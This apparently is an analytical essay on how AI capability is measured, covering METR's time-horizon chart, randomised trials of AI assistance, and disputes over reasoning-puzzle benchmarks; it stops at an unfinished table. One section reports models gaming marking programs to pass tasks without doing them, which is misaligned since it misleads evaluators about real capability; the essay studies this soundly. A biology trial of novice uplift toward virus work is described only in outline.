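METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this with METR's own data on 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced the straight line in log₂ t with a flexible curve f:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × f(log₂ t)

The function f converts the time a task takes humans into its difficulty for AI. The data determine the shape of f, subject only to the condition that difficulty cannot fall as human time rises. All the models share the same f. In a fuller version, each task can also be easier or harder than f predicts from its human time.

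The fitted curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. There, a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for a model. A model slightly too weak for the 3-minute tasks and one just strong enough for the 30-minute tasks have nearly the same ability, but the second model's horizon is ten times the first's. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is also a tenfold improvement, but it takes a much larger gain in ability.

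To check whether the flexible curve was just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian left out some families of related tasks, fitted the curves to the rest and predicted the results for those left out. On average, their curves did better than the straight line on all 12 measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models of the GPT-4 era with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

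The reanalysis therefore casts more doubt on part of the chart's history than on its recent values. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and they find that human time predicts difficulty well across the whole suite. They also plotted the models' estimated abilities (the α values) instead of horizons. After rescaling, these abilities matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons did. METR's chart thus seems to record ability on its suite well, even where the labels in minutes are misleading.

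However, the flat stretch suggests that difficulty may not keep rising with the logarithm of human time beyond 30 hours. If one-week and one-month tasks turn out to be about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could move the horizon from one week to one month. If difficulty rises more steeply at those lengths, the horizon could almost stop growing while models continue to improve. A straight-line fit would not show either change.

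### Runs in which the model cheated

A model can sometimes get the marking program to accept its answer without doing the task. METR looks for such runs automatically and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before METR settles the score. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if the runs it judged to be cheating counted as failures, and at over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 24, or between four and five doublings, which is a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

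The factor is so large partly because the model was near the limit of what the suite could measure. It failed few of the long tasks, so changing the scores of a few runs could move the 50% point a long way. METR itself warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

Neither figure quite measures the model's capacity. Counting runs in which the model cheated as successes makes the horizon too high, but counting them all as failures may make it too low, because the model might have done the task honestly if there had been no shortcut. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a success rate should cover only genuine attempts, which suggests leaving these runs out. But if a model cheats mostly on tasks it cannot do, the remaining runs would come disproportionately from tasks it can do, and the horizon would again be too high.

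A company that wants the work done can reasonably count the runs as failures, since it cannot use the result. For an evaluator of dangerous abilities, a figure that is too low is a more serious error than one that is too high. The best remedy for both is to close the shortcut and run the task again. METR had already changed or removed some tasks in January because models could easily exploit them.

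### Objections to the tasks and the human times

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. He first objects that its tasks are unrealistic. METR's original paper lists several ways they differ from real work, such as automatic marking, a stable environment, few penalties for a single mistake and no other people to deal with. METR also rated its longer tasks for "messiness", meaning how many features they shared with difficult real-world work. No model in that paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the main result.

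METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most real jobs and that models do worse on messier ones. The 30% figure is out of date, since the paper covered models released up to early 2025. Messier tasks may also be longer on average, which would explain some of the failures. But Witkin is right that the main chart leaves out the gap between cleaner and messier tasks, and METR's own reviews strengthen his case, since they found patches that passed their tests but were not fit to merge.

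Witkin also objects to the human times. He estimates that METR had about three successful timings per task, from engineers it recruited mainly through its staff's professional contacts. It paid them by the hour, which rewards slow work, although it also paid bonuses for speed.

A uniform error in these times would matter less than Witkin suggests. If every time were twice as long as it should be, every horizon would also be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. Suppose the times are correct for one-hour tasks but four times too long for 32-hour tasks. An apparent rise in horizon from 1 hour to 32 would then really be a rise from 1 hour to 8, which is three doublings instead of five. METR has the fewest measured times for long tasks, so this kind of error is hardest to rule out for the newest models.

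Witkin is also concerned about contamination. Of the 35 task families he identified in the original suite, eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks. Models could therefore have raised some of their scores through memorisation, but public solutions do not always raise scores, as the Llemma models' results on GSM1k showed. To produce the whole trend, memorisation would have to help each generation of models with longer tasks than the last. It may account for some of the growth, but probably not for an increase from minutes to many hours.

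Marcus's *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025) raises a more basic objection. It praises the care that went into METR's problems but calls the premise flawed, in part because METR rates each problem's difficulty by how long it takes a person. For METR's software tasks, the close relation between human time and AI success answers this objection well, because human time only has to predict a machine's results, even if it doesn't measure how hard the task is for the machine.

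In other fields, the time a task takes humans often does not predict whether AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own attempt to extend the method to questions about videos, where human time and AI success were only weakly related. They also cite an April 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found human time a poor predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. In fields where the relationship is this weak, a model may have no meaningful time horizon.

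Marcus also argues in a later essay that a 16-hour horizon on software tasks does not mean a model can do most things a person can do in that time, such as watch a new two-hour film and discuss the important points of its plot. METR agrees in its answers to common questions. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, and says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate every job.

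Marcus and METR disagree more about the future. Marcus compares people who extend the curve to someone who sees a baby double its weight in a few months and expects the doubling to continue until college. Asked about other curves, METR says it has seen no sign of growth slowing, so an S-shaped curve fits poorly. But METR also notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential. Its data can therefore show that growth has been exponential so far, but not when that might stop.

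### Horizons inside OpenAI and Google

If the horizon predicts real work, it should agree with results from companies that use AI agents every day. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed research tasks at the company without help. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. Google published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model.

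Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, compared these results with METR's scale and found a large gap at 80% success:

| Company | 80% horizon on internal tasks | Naam's ratio | Extrapolated horizon that the ratio implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 16 minutes (after Naam's adjustment) | 33 | about 9 hours |
| Google | about 9 minutes | 41 | about 6 hours |

Naam calculated the ratios himself, and METR did not measure the longer horizons he used. He extrapolated them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each rise of about five points on the index, so an error of that size in the extrapolation would halve or double a ratio. For OpenAI, he also raised the internal figure above the one the company reported, to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faulty tools.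 Without that adjustment, the ratio would be larger than 33.

Much of the gap arises because the two scales are based on different people's times. METR's times are for skilled people who are new to the project, such as a contractor or a recent hire. The internal times are presumably for the company's own researchers, who know the code. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times as fast as METR's workers. At that rate, a 16-minute task at OpenAI would be a task of 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale, and the ratios would shrink to about 3 and 4.

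In METR's tests, the person and the model get the same instructions, which contain everything they need. Inside a company, the researcher also remembers earlier conversations and failed experiments, which the agent may not have been given. The same model, with the same programming skill, can therefore do worse relative to the person than it did in the tests.

Another difference is that METR chooses clearly specified tasks that a program can mark, while researchers ask for whatever they need at the time. Researchers may also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which would hold down the internal success rate. Together, these differences could plausibly account for most of Naam's ratios, but nobody has measured each one separately.

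Naam's further claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations. OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check. Suppose that typical tasks in the two groups take 2 hours 50 minutes and 5 hours 40 minutes. Drawing METR's kind of curve through the two success rates then gives these horizons:

| | March | October |
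|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October 80% figure happens to equal Naam's, although it includes no adjustment. A change of one percentage point in the success rate for the longer tasks would move either 80% figure by about four minutes, so the rise from 13 to 16 minutes could be noise. The 50% horizon is less sensitive. It grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, or one doubling every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's recent trend. The slow growth that Naam found may therefore apply mainly to reliability.

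Failures unrelated to task length would produce this pattern. If one request in five at every task length is impossible as written or needs information the agent does not have, no model can succeed more than 80% of the time at any length. A model's 50% horizon can still grow as it gets better at the other requests. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove some of these failures, but he had to estimate how common they were.

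METR's horizon is thus a reasonable guide to progress on well-specified software tasks, but a poor guide to the length of task a company can delegate without checking the result. For delegation, the kind of work can matter more than its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. These groups may also differ in task length, but their success rates span 54 points, compared with a gap of 11 points between OpenAI's two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks.

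## Test scores compared with randomised trials

OpenAI's internal success rates measure how often its agents completed real requests, but not whether its researchers got more done because of them. To find that out, someone has to compare people who have a model with similar people who don't. Psychologists call an outcome that matters outside a test a *criterion*, and if test scores agree with that outcome, they count this as criterion evidence for the test. For a medical licensing exam, the criterion might be how many mistakes doctors later make.

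For an AI model, the criterion is often how well people do with its help. Comparing users with non-users can mislead, because people choose whether to use AI. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found that the programmers at one company who adopted AI tools early had already been producing far more than their colleagues. In a randomised trial, access to the model is assigned at random, so the groups otherwise differ only by chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

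### Medical advice to the public

Language models get near-perfect results on tests of medical knowledge and pass the US licensing exam, according to heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?*. Health authorities are considering whether chatbots could be patients' first point of contact. Researchers at the University of Oxford ran a trial to test how well members of the public do with a chatbot's help. They released the results as a preprint in 2025 and published them in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

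Adlam's *LLM chatbots look smart in tests* reports that the trial had 1,298 adult participants in the UK and used ten medical scenarios written by doctors. Some participants consulted one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever sources they normally would. The models did well when the researchers tested them alone, but the people who consulted them did not. EMJ's *Why do AI Medical Assistants Fail in the Real World?* adds that neither benchmark scores nor tests with simulated patients predicted how poorly people would do.

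Exam questions failed to predict this because they supply all the relevant facts. Simulated patients should have been a better guide, since the model has to hold a conversation with them, but they presumably described their symptoms more clearly than real people do or made better use of the replies. The researchers also read 30 of the real conversations. According to Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information back. Thirty conversations are too few to measure how much each problem contributed.

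A calculation with invented numbers shows how a capable model can still produce poor results. Suppose that people describe their symptoms fully 60% of the time, that the model then names the right condition 90% of the time, and that people accept a correct answer 70% of the time. If an incomplete description always leads to a wrong answer, people end up with the right one in

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 38%

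of cases. A model that was always right would raise this only to 42%, but full descriptions from every user would raise it to 63%. An exam score estimates only the 90%.

The model still contributed to the other two numbers. A good doctor asks about symptoms the patient has left out, and a model that did the same would get more complete descriptions. The trial therefore gives little reason to doubt that the models could diagnose a condition from a full description. It is better evidence that they were poor at getting that description from an untrained person, a separate capacity that exam questions do not test.

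### Programmers who were slower with AI

In two earlier experiments, programmers using AI finished set tasks 21% and 56% faster, but the tasks were artificial, and some probably resembled the models' training data. Studies of real work found increases of 14 to 51% in counts such as lines of code or pull requests. Those counts can rise without any gain in productivity if AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

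Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided both problems in a trial run by METR. They recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did a simulated coin toss decide whether they could use AI on a task. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. The measure was

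change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a 39% reduction, and experts in machine learning had predicted 38%.

The developers' forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, so they could tell long tasks from short ones, but they misjudged the effect of AI. Any survey that asks people how much AI has helped them may contain the same error.

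The evidence that AI slowed the developers down is moderate, because there were only 16 of them and the confidence interval almost reaches zero. The evidence against the large time savings that everyone expected is much stronger, because the interval excludes them by a wide margin. The 19% estimate includes a statistical adjustment that makes the slowdown smaller. The raw averages differed by 34%, partly because the tasks randomly assigned to allow AI were slightly harder, according to the developers' own forecasts.

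Screen recordings suggest that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but also had to write prompts, wait for answers and check them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. The slowdown was larger on tasks they knew well, and many said the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the project.

The models could do some programming, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes passed a project's tests on its own in a separate METR study. The trial is also consistent with METR's time horizon, because the trial's developers knew their code far better than the newcomers whose times the horizon is based on.

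Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings, such as new projects or unfamiliar code. One participant writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that a slowdown is plausible for that kind of task and those models, but expects people to read too much into the result.

### The tasks developers kept back

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then, many developers relied on agents that could carry out a whole programming task. METR (2026) reported these results the following February:

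| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates point to a speed-up, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data only very weak evidence of how large the speed-up was, because developers had begun to avoid working without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse.

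Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour without AI. AI halves the time for 40 of them and makes no difference to the other 60, so it saves 20% overall. If the developer withholds 20 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the saving on the remaining 80 is 12.5%. Random assignment still makes the comparison fair for those 80 tasks, but they no longer represent the developer's work.

METR thinks its estimates probably understate the true speed-up for this reason. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) gives a rough idea of how large it could be, starting from a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and reaching about 20% under assumptions chosen to favour a large effect. That is less than many developers claim, though the calculation relies on guesses about the tasks and people missing from the data.

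Other problems affected the measurement itself. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

METR is therefore changing the design. It may run shorter trials with higher pay, or give everyone the same fixed tasks. It could also randomly assign each developer to work either with AI on every task or without it entirely. This would prevent developers from withholding particular tasks, but more of them might refuse to join, and the trial would be less likely to detect a real effect.

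Time saved can also overstate the value gained, because AI can change which tasks people take on. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive dashboard much faster than by hand, but might otherwise have done without it. For this reason, METR (2026) asked about value in its early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers. The survey avoids the problem but relies on people's own estimates, which were badly wrong in the first trial.

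### Novices in a biology laboratory

Leading models outperform experts on several written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. This worries governments and AI companies, because a model that can answer such questions might help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that do well on written tests also help novices in the laboratory.

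The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave each of them four hours of training in using language models. They then randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without language models. They had chosen the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, and the versions in the trial ran without the usual safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of producing a virus. The main outcome, fixed in advance, was completion of the three core tasks.

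| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture, one of the core tasks | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| A typical task (estimated afterwards) | – | – | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

Only four people with models and five without completed all three core tasks. The difference is not statistically significant, and the interval around the ratio includes both a large reduction in success and more than a doubling.

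Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. They planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them. At the success rate they actually saw in the internet group, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It would therefore have missed such an effect 64% of the time. If the models made no difference, a trial with the usual 5% rate of false alarms would find nothing 95% of the time. The likelihood ratio is

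0.95 / 0.64 ≈ 1.5

The lack of a significant difference therefore makes "no effect" only about 1.5 times as likely, relative to a doubling of the odds, as it was before the trial. It is stronger evidence against a tripling, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting. Relative to a tripling, "no effect" becomes about 3.5 times as likely as before (0.95/0.27).

The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical analysis. It gave the estimate of 1.42 for a typical task and an 85.5% probability that the models helped at all. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome fixed in advance. But participants with models also did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, which makes a modest benefit more plausible than none.

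Several factors may explain the gap between the written tests and the laboratory. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Some of the skill is easier to show than to describe, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. However, the models often gave wrong answers on a task that involved analysing genetic sequences, so the novices were not responsible for every failure.

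Participants who used the models more did not do clearly better at cell culture. This is weak evidence that the models were useless, because the amount each person used them was not randomised. People who were struggling may have asked the models more questions, which would hide a benefit.

Hong and colleagues warn that their results do not estimate the worst case. Someone with more practice or better software might get much more help from the same models, and the trial used models from mid-2025, which are no longer the best. But the trial also supplied the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks, so even the few who succeeded had not shown that they could complete such a project on their own.

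### More code, but few more releases

Software companies keep records of what their programmers produce, so researchers can follow far more people than they could in a trial. He and colleagues analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, active developers were opening 44.3 pull requests a month on average, up from 21.2 before the announcement.

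AI use was not randomised, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adoption, adjusting for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by a factor of 1.46 at April 2026 levels of use. The size of the effect is uncertain, because their simplest estimate of the average effect since adoption was 42%, but two methods designed for staggered adoption gave 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level.

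The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. It would probably have shrunk if developers had reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, as Goodhart's law suggests they might. The gains also began when each developer started using AI, not when the company announced the goal. He and colleagues take these findings as evidence against gaming, though the findings do not show how much the added code was worth.

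However, a merged pull request had become weaker evidence that a colleague had examined the code. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% before the goal to 68% as automated review spread. The share with written comments from a person fell from about 39% to 21%, and the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but would not reveal code that is harder to maintain.

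In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, from writing code to releasing it. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. Commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180% with all the tools together, but the number of projects people worked on rose by 50% and releases by only 30%.

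The 180% includes work by agents that run without supervision, while the 30% does not, because the researchers could not isolate those agents' effect on releases. The last column below excludes their work from every figure, which makes the gap slightly smaller, but it is still large.

| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, calculated | Autocomplete and interactive agents, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
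| Lines of code | +228% | starting value | +970% |
| Files changed | +51% | +54% | +238% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +145% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +77% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +39% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +31% |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline by human bottlenecks. Each stage combines material from the stage before with human work, such as reviewing or testing, and more of one cannot easily replace the other. If x is the factor by which the earlier stage's output has grown, and the amount of human work stays the same, their estimates imply that the next stage grows by a factor of

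(0.75 × x⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The 0.75 is the weight on the earlier stage's output, and the power of −3 reflects how poorly that output substitutes for human work. The "calculated" column comes from applying the formula five times, starting with the measured rise in lines of code. As x grows, the first term shrinks towards zero, so the next stage can grow by a factor of at most 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. Under these assumptions, even unlimited code would increase the number of files changed by no more than 59%.

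The researchers chose the formula's two parameters to fit the figures in the table, so the close match is not independent support for the formula. When they applied it to interactive agents, it predicted only about a third of the actual gains in files, commits and pull requests. They attribute the difference to these agents also helping with the later stages, which means the limit can move as the tools improve.

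Even released software may attract no users. The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from 30,000–50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. Demirer and colleagues measure use by the total number of ratings that new apps receive in their first three months, and this total did not increase. The share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find good ones. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

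The share of code that AI writes is a similarly poor guide to how much AI increases programmers' output. According to *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), AI writes an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised programmers' quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%.

### Separating the model from its users

A trial that compares people with and without a model measures how well person and model work together, so it cannot show by itself which of them limited the result. Researchers can narrow this down by testing the model alone on the same cases, as the Oxford team did. If the model does well alone but people using it do badly, the problem lies in the conversation or in what people do with the answers. Testing the model alone is harder for laboratory work, because a language model cannot carry out the physical tasks.

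People may also get more out of the same model after a year's experience with it. In a study by He and colleagues, the gain in pull requests grew as developers used AI more. They could not separate this growth from the effect of better models, because an invented model release date showed as large an effect in their analysis as the real ones. Demirer and colleagues think better models were the main cause. Among people who had adopted Claude Code soon after its launch, the gain rose sharply once Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. Early users of an autocomplete tool whose underlying model stayed the same showed no such rise.

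That contrast supports their explanation but does not prove it, because there is less to learn about accepting suggested lines than about directing an agent. A direct test would randomly assign experienced users an old or a new model. If those with the old model still did much better than they had as beginners, practice would explain part of the gain.

The same design could show whether benchmark scores predict usefulness by assigning people to models with very different scores. Programmers in METR's trials and novices in the laboratory trial chose among several models, so the trials do not show whether people did better with a higher-scoring one. They are good evidence that a high score does not guarantee a large benefit, but they do not show that scores and benefits are unrelated.

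How much the cause of a poor result matters depends on the decision. If a health service wants to offer a chatbot to the public and patients fare poorly with it in a trial, that is a reason to wait, whether the model or the patients caused it. An evaluator who wants to know what a skilled and determined person could do with a model cannot rely on a trial of novices with four hours' training, because it could greatly underestimate what such a person could do.

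## When a failed test does not show a missing capacity

A test of a model on its own, like a trial with novice users, can underestimate a capacity if passing also requires something else, such as writing a very long answer, following a particular format or remembering earlier steps.

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a failed test suggests that a system lacks a capacity. Suppose 95% of systems without the capacity fail, but only 10% of systems with it do. A failure is then 9.5 times as likely from a system without the capacity as from one with it. If the answer format raises the failure rate of capable systems to 80%, the ratio drops to about 1.2, and a failure is almost no evidence that the capacity is missing.

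### Fair comparisons and auxiliary factors

Image-recognition systems can be about as accurate as people and still make mistakes that no person would make. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, the psychologist Chaz Firestone asks how to tell whether such a difference is deep or superficial. He applies the distinction between competence and performance and argues that a fair comparison must put people and machines under similar constraints. For example, someone who knows how to multiply will often get a 20-digit product wrong without paper. A researcher comparing people with a model on such problems should let both write down their working, or neither.

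People can also hold machines to a standard that people don't meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) gives the example of grammar, where linguists may excuse a speaker's slips but expect near-perfect accuracy from a model. Researchers could correct this by excusing some of the model's errors too, or by counting the speaker's errors when both take the same test.

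In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf criticise the assumption that a failed test always shows a missing capacity, which they call *auxiliary oversight*. A model may instead fail because of an *auxiliary factor*, their term for anything that affects performance but is not part of the capacity being tested. These factors include extra demands of the task, limits on how much computation a model can do before it answers, and interference between mechanisms inside it. Tests of grammar, for example, can differ in their extra demands. A researcher can ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical, or check whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. A model may fail the first test and pass the second, because only the first requires it to answer questions about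 grammar.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, a paper from Apple, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), started a public dispute about how much such factors matter. It tested *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out their working at length before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made harder without changing the basic rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Size n | Fewest moves |
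|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of discs to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | Discs | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap red and blue checkers on a line by sliding and jumping forward | Checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with another's agent unless their own is there | Pairs | 11 for three pairs |
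| Blocks World | Rearrange stacks of blocks | Blocks | Depends on the arrangement |

They analysed 25 answers per model for each puzzle and size, and checked every move with a program. They kept only answers in the right format, which removed formatting as an auxiliary factor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of text) per answer.

On the easiest puzzles, ordinary versions of these models matched or beat the reasoning versions. The reasoning versions did better at medium difficulty, but both scored close to zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, scores began to collapse at seven or eight discs. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write less working, although they were well below their output limit. Even giving them the solution method did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed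 to develop general problem-solving abilities.

### Answers that were too long or did not exist

The researcher Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a comment that he says Anthropic's Claude Opus mostly wrote. Lawsen objected that some of the puzzles were impossible to solve.

To move n discs in the Tower of Hanoi, a player has to move the top n − 1 discs to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the other n − 1 on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves,

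M(n) = 2 × M(n − 1) + 1

The shortest solution to the Tower of Hanoi with n discs takes 2^n − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767. At about 10 tokens a move, the full list would need roughly 330,000 tokens, five times the limit. Twelve discs would fit, at about 41,000 tokens, but 13 would need about 82,000 and exceed the limit.

The original River Crossing experiments included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people. These puzzles have no solution, so a perfect reasoner would also have scored zero. Failing them is not evidence of a missing capacity, because failure is equally likely with or without it.

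Shojaee and colleagues later dropped the Tower of Hanoi above 12 discs and River Crossing above five pairs, but replied that the collapse came much earlier. With eight discs, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40, far below any length limit. Lawsen accepts that the collapse comes before the limit, but suggests that models choose to stop because the answer is getting long. One model wrote, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." Choosing to stop could explain why a list of moves is unfinished, but not why it contains a wrong move.

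Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and most of the programs worked, although he ran only a few trials. This is good evidence that the models knew the method, but weaker evidence that they could have discovered it, because, as Shojaee and colleagues point out, standard programs for these puzzles probably appear in the training data. Memory could also help with the original task. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) notes that asking for the whole solution at once may let a model recite one it has memorised.

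### What weakness remained

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the two disputed tests with Gemini 2.5 Pro, running each version ten times. They used only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. The model had little trouble with three pairs and a two-person boat, where the models Apple tested had mostly failed, and it reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat.

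The 100-pair result is less impressive than it sounds. A boat for four can repeatedly take two pairs across and bring one back, so everyone stays with their own agent. This takes 197 crossings but almost no planning. The method fails with a boat for three, which cannot hold two pairs, and the model had the most difficulty with five pairs and a boat for three. The length of a solution is therefore a poor guide to how hard it is to find.

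Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so no single answer was long. The model still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more discs. The length limit was therefore not the main cause of the failures, at least for this model.

Occasional errors could make a model's score collapse suddenly even if it understood the puzzle. If a model got each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve five discs 73% of the time, seven discs 28% and eight discs 8%. But Apple's results do not fit a constant error rate. At the eight-disc rate of one error every 40 moves, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have failed the 31-move puzzle with five discs more than half the time, but it solved it almost every time.

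Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small errors in how a model attends to earlier text build up together until they cross a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, r for the amount of noise and q for the number of plausible kinds of wrong answer. When q is 2, it simplifies to

accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r × c²))

where c is the length of the task. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at a length of 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200. They tested the full formula on eight repetitive tasks, three models and about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well, deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. They offer it as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

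If errors build up over a long answer, doing each step separately should help. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, split a 20-disc Tower of Hanoi into single moves and chose each move by repeated votes. Their system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. But the software around the models divided the work and combined the votes, so the result does not show that a model could do the whole task unaided.

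The same approach works less well on Checker Jumping than on the Tower of Hanoi. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the solution method and prompted them separately for each move. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 discs, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move. On larger Checker Jumping puzzles, it made almost no errors on most moves but got a few moves wrong more than half the time.

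Voting corrects occasional errors but not consistent ones. With three votes, an 8% error rate falls to about 2%, but a 60% error rate rises to 65% if the wrong votes all agree. Pushkin and Abbé had o4-mini work out several moves ahead at a time and combined the overlapping predictions. It could then solve puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, compared with 11 when it was given each move in isolation. Different models struggled with different moves, so the difficulty did not come from the puzzle alone.

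Apple's results remain good evidence that the models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out long procedures on their own. They are much weaker evidence that the models could not reason about the puzzles, because a system can know the right method and still make a mistake in one of 255 steps.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and win. The score depends on how many actions the player takes compared with people, not just on the share of games won. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, published scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort.

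| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
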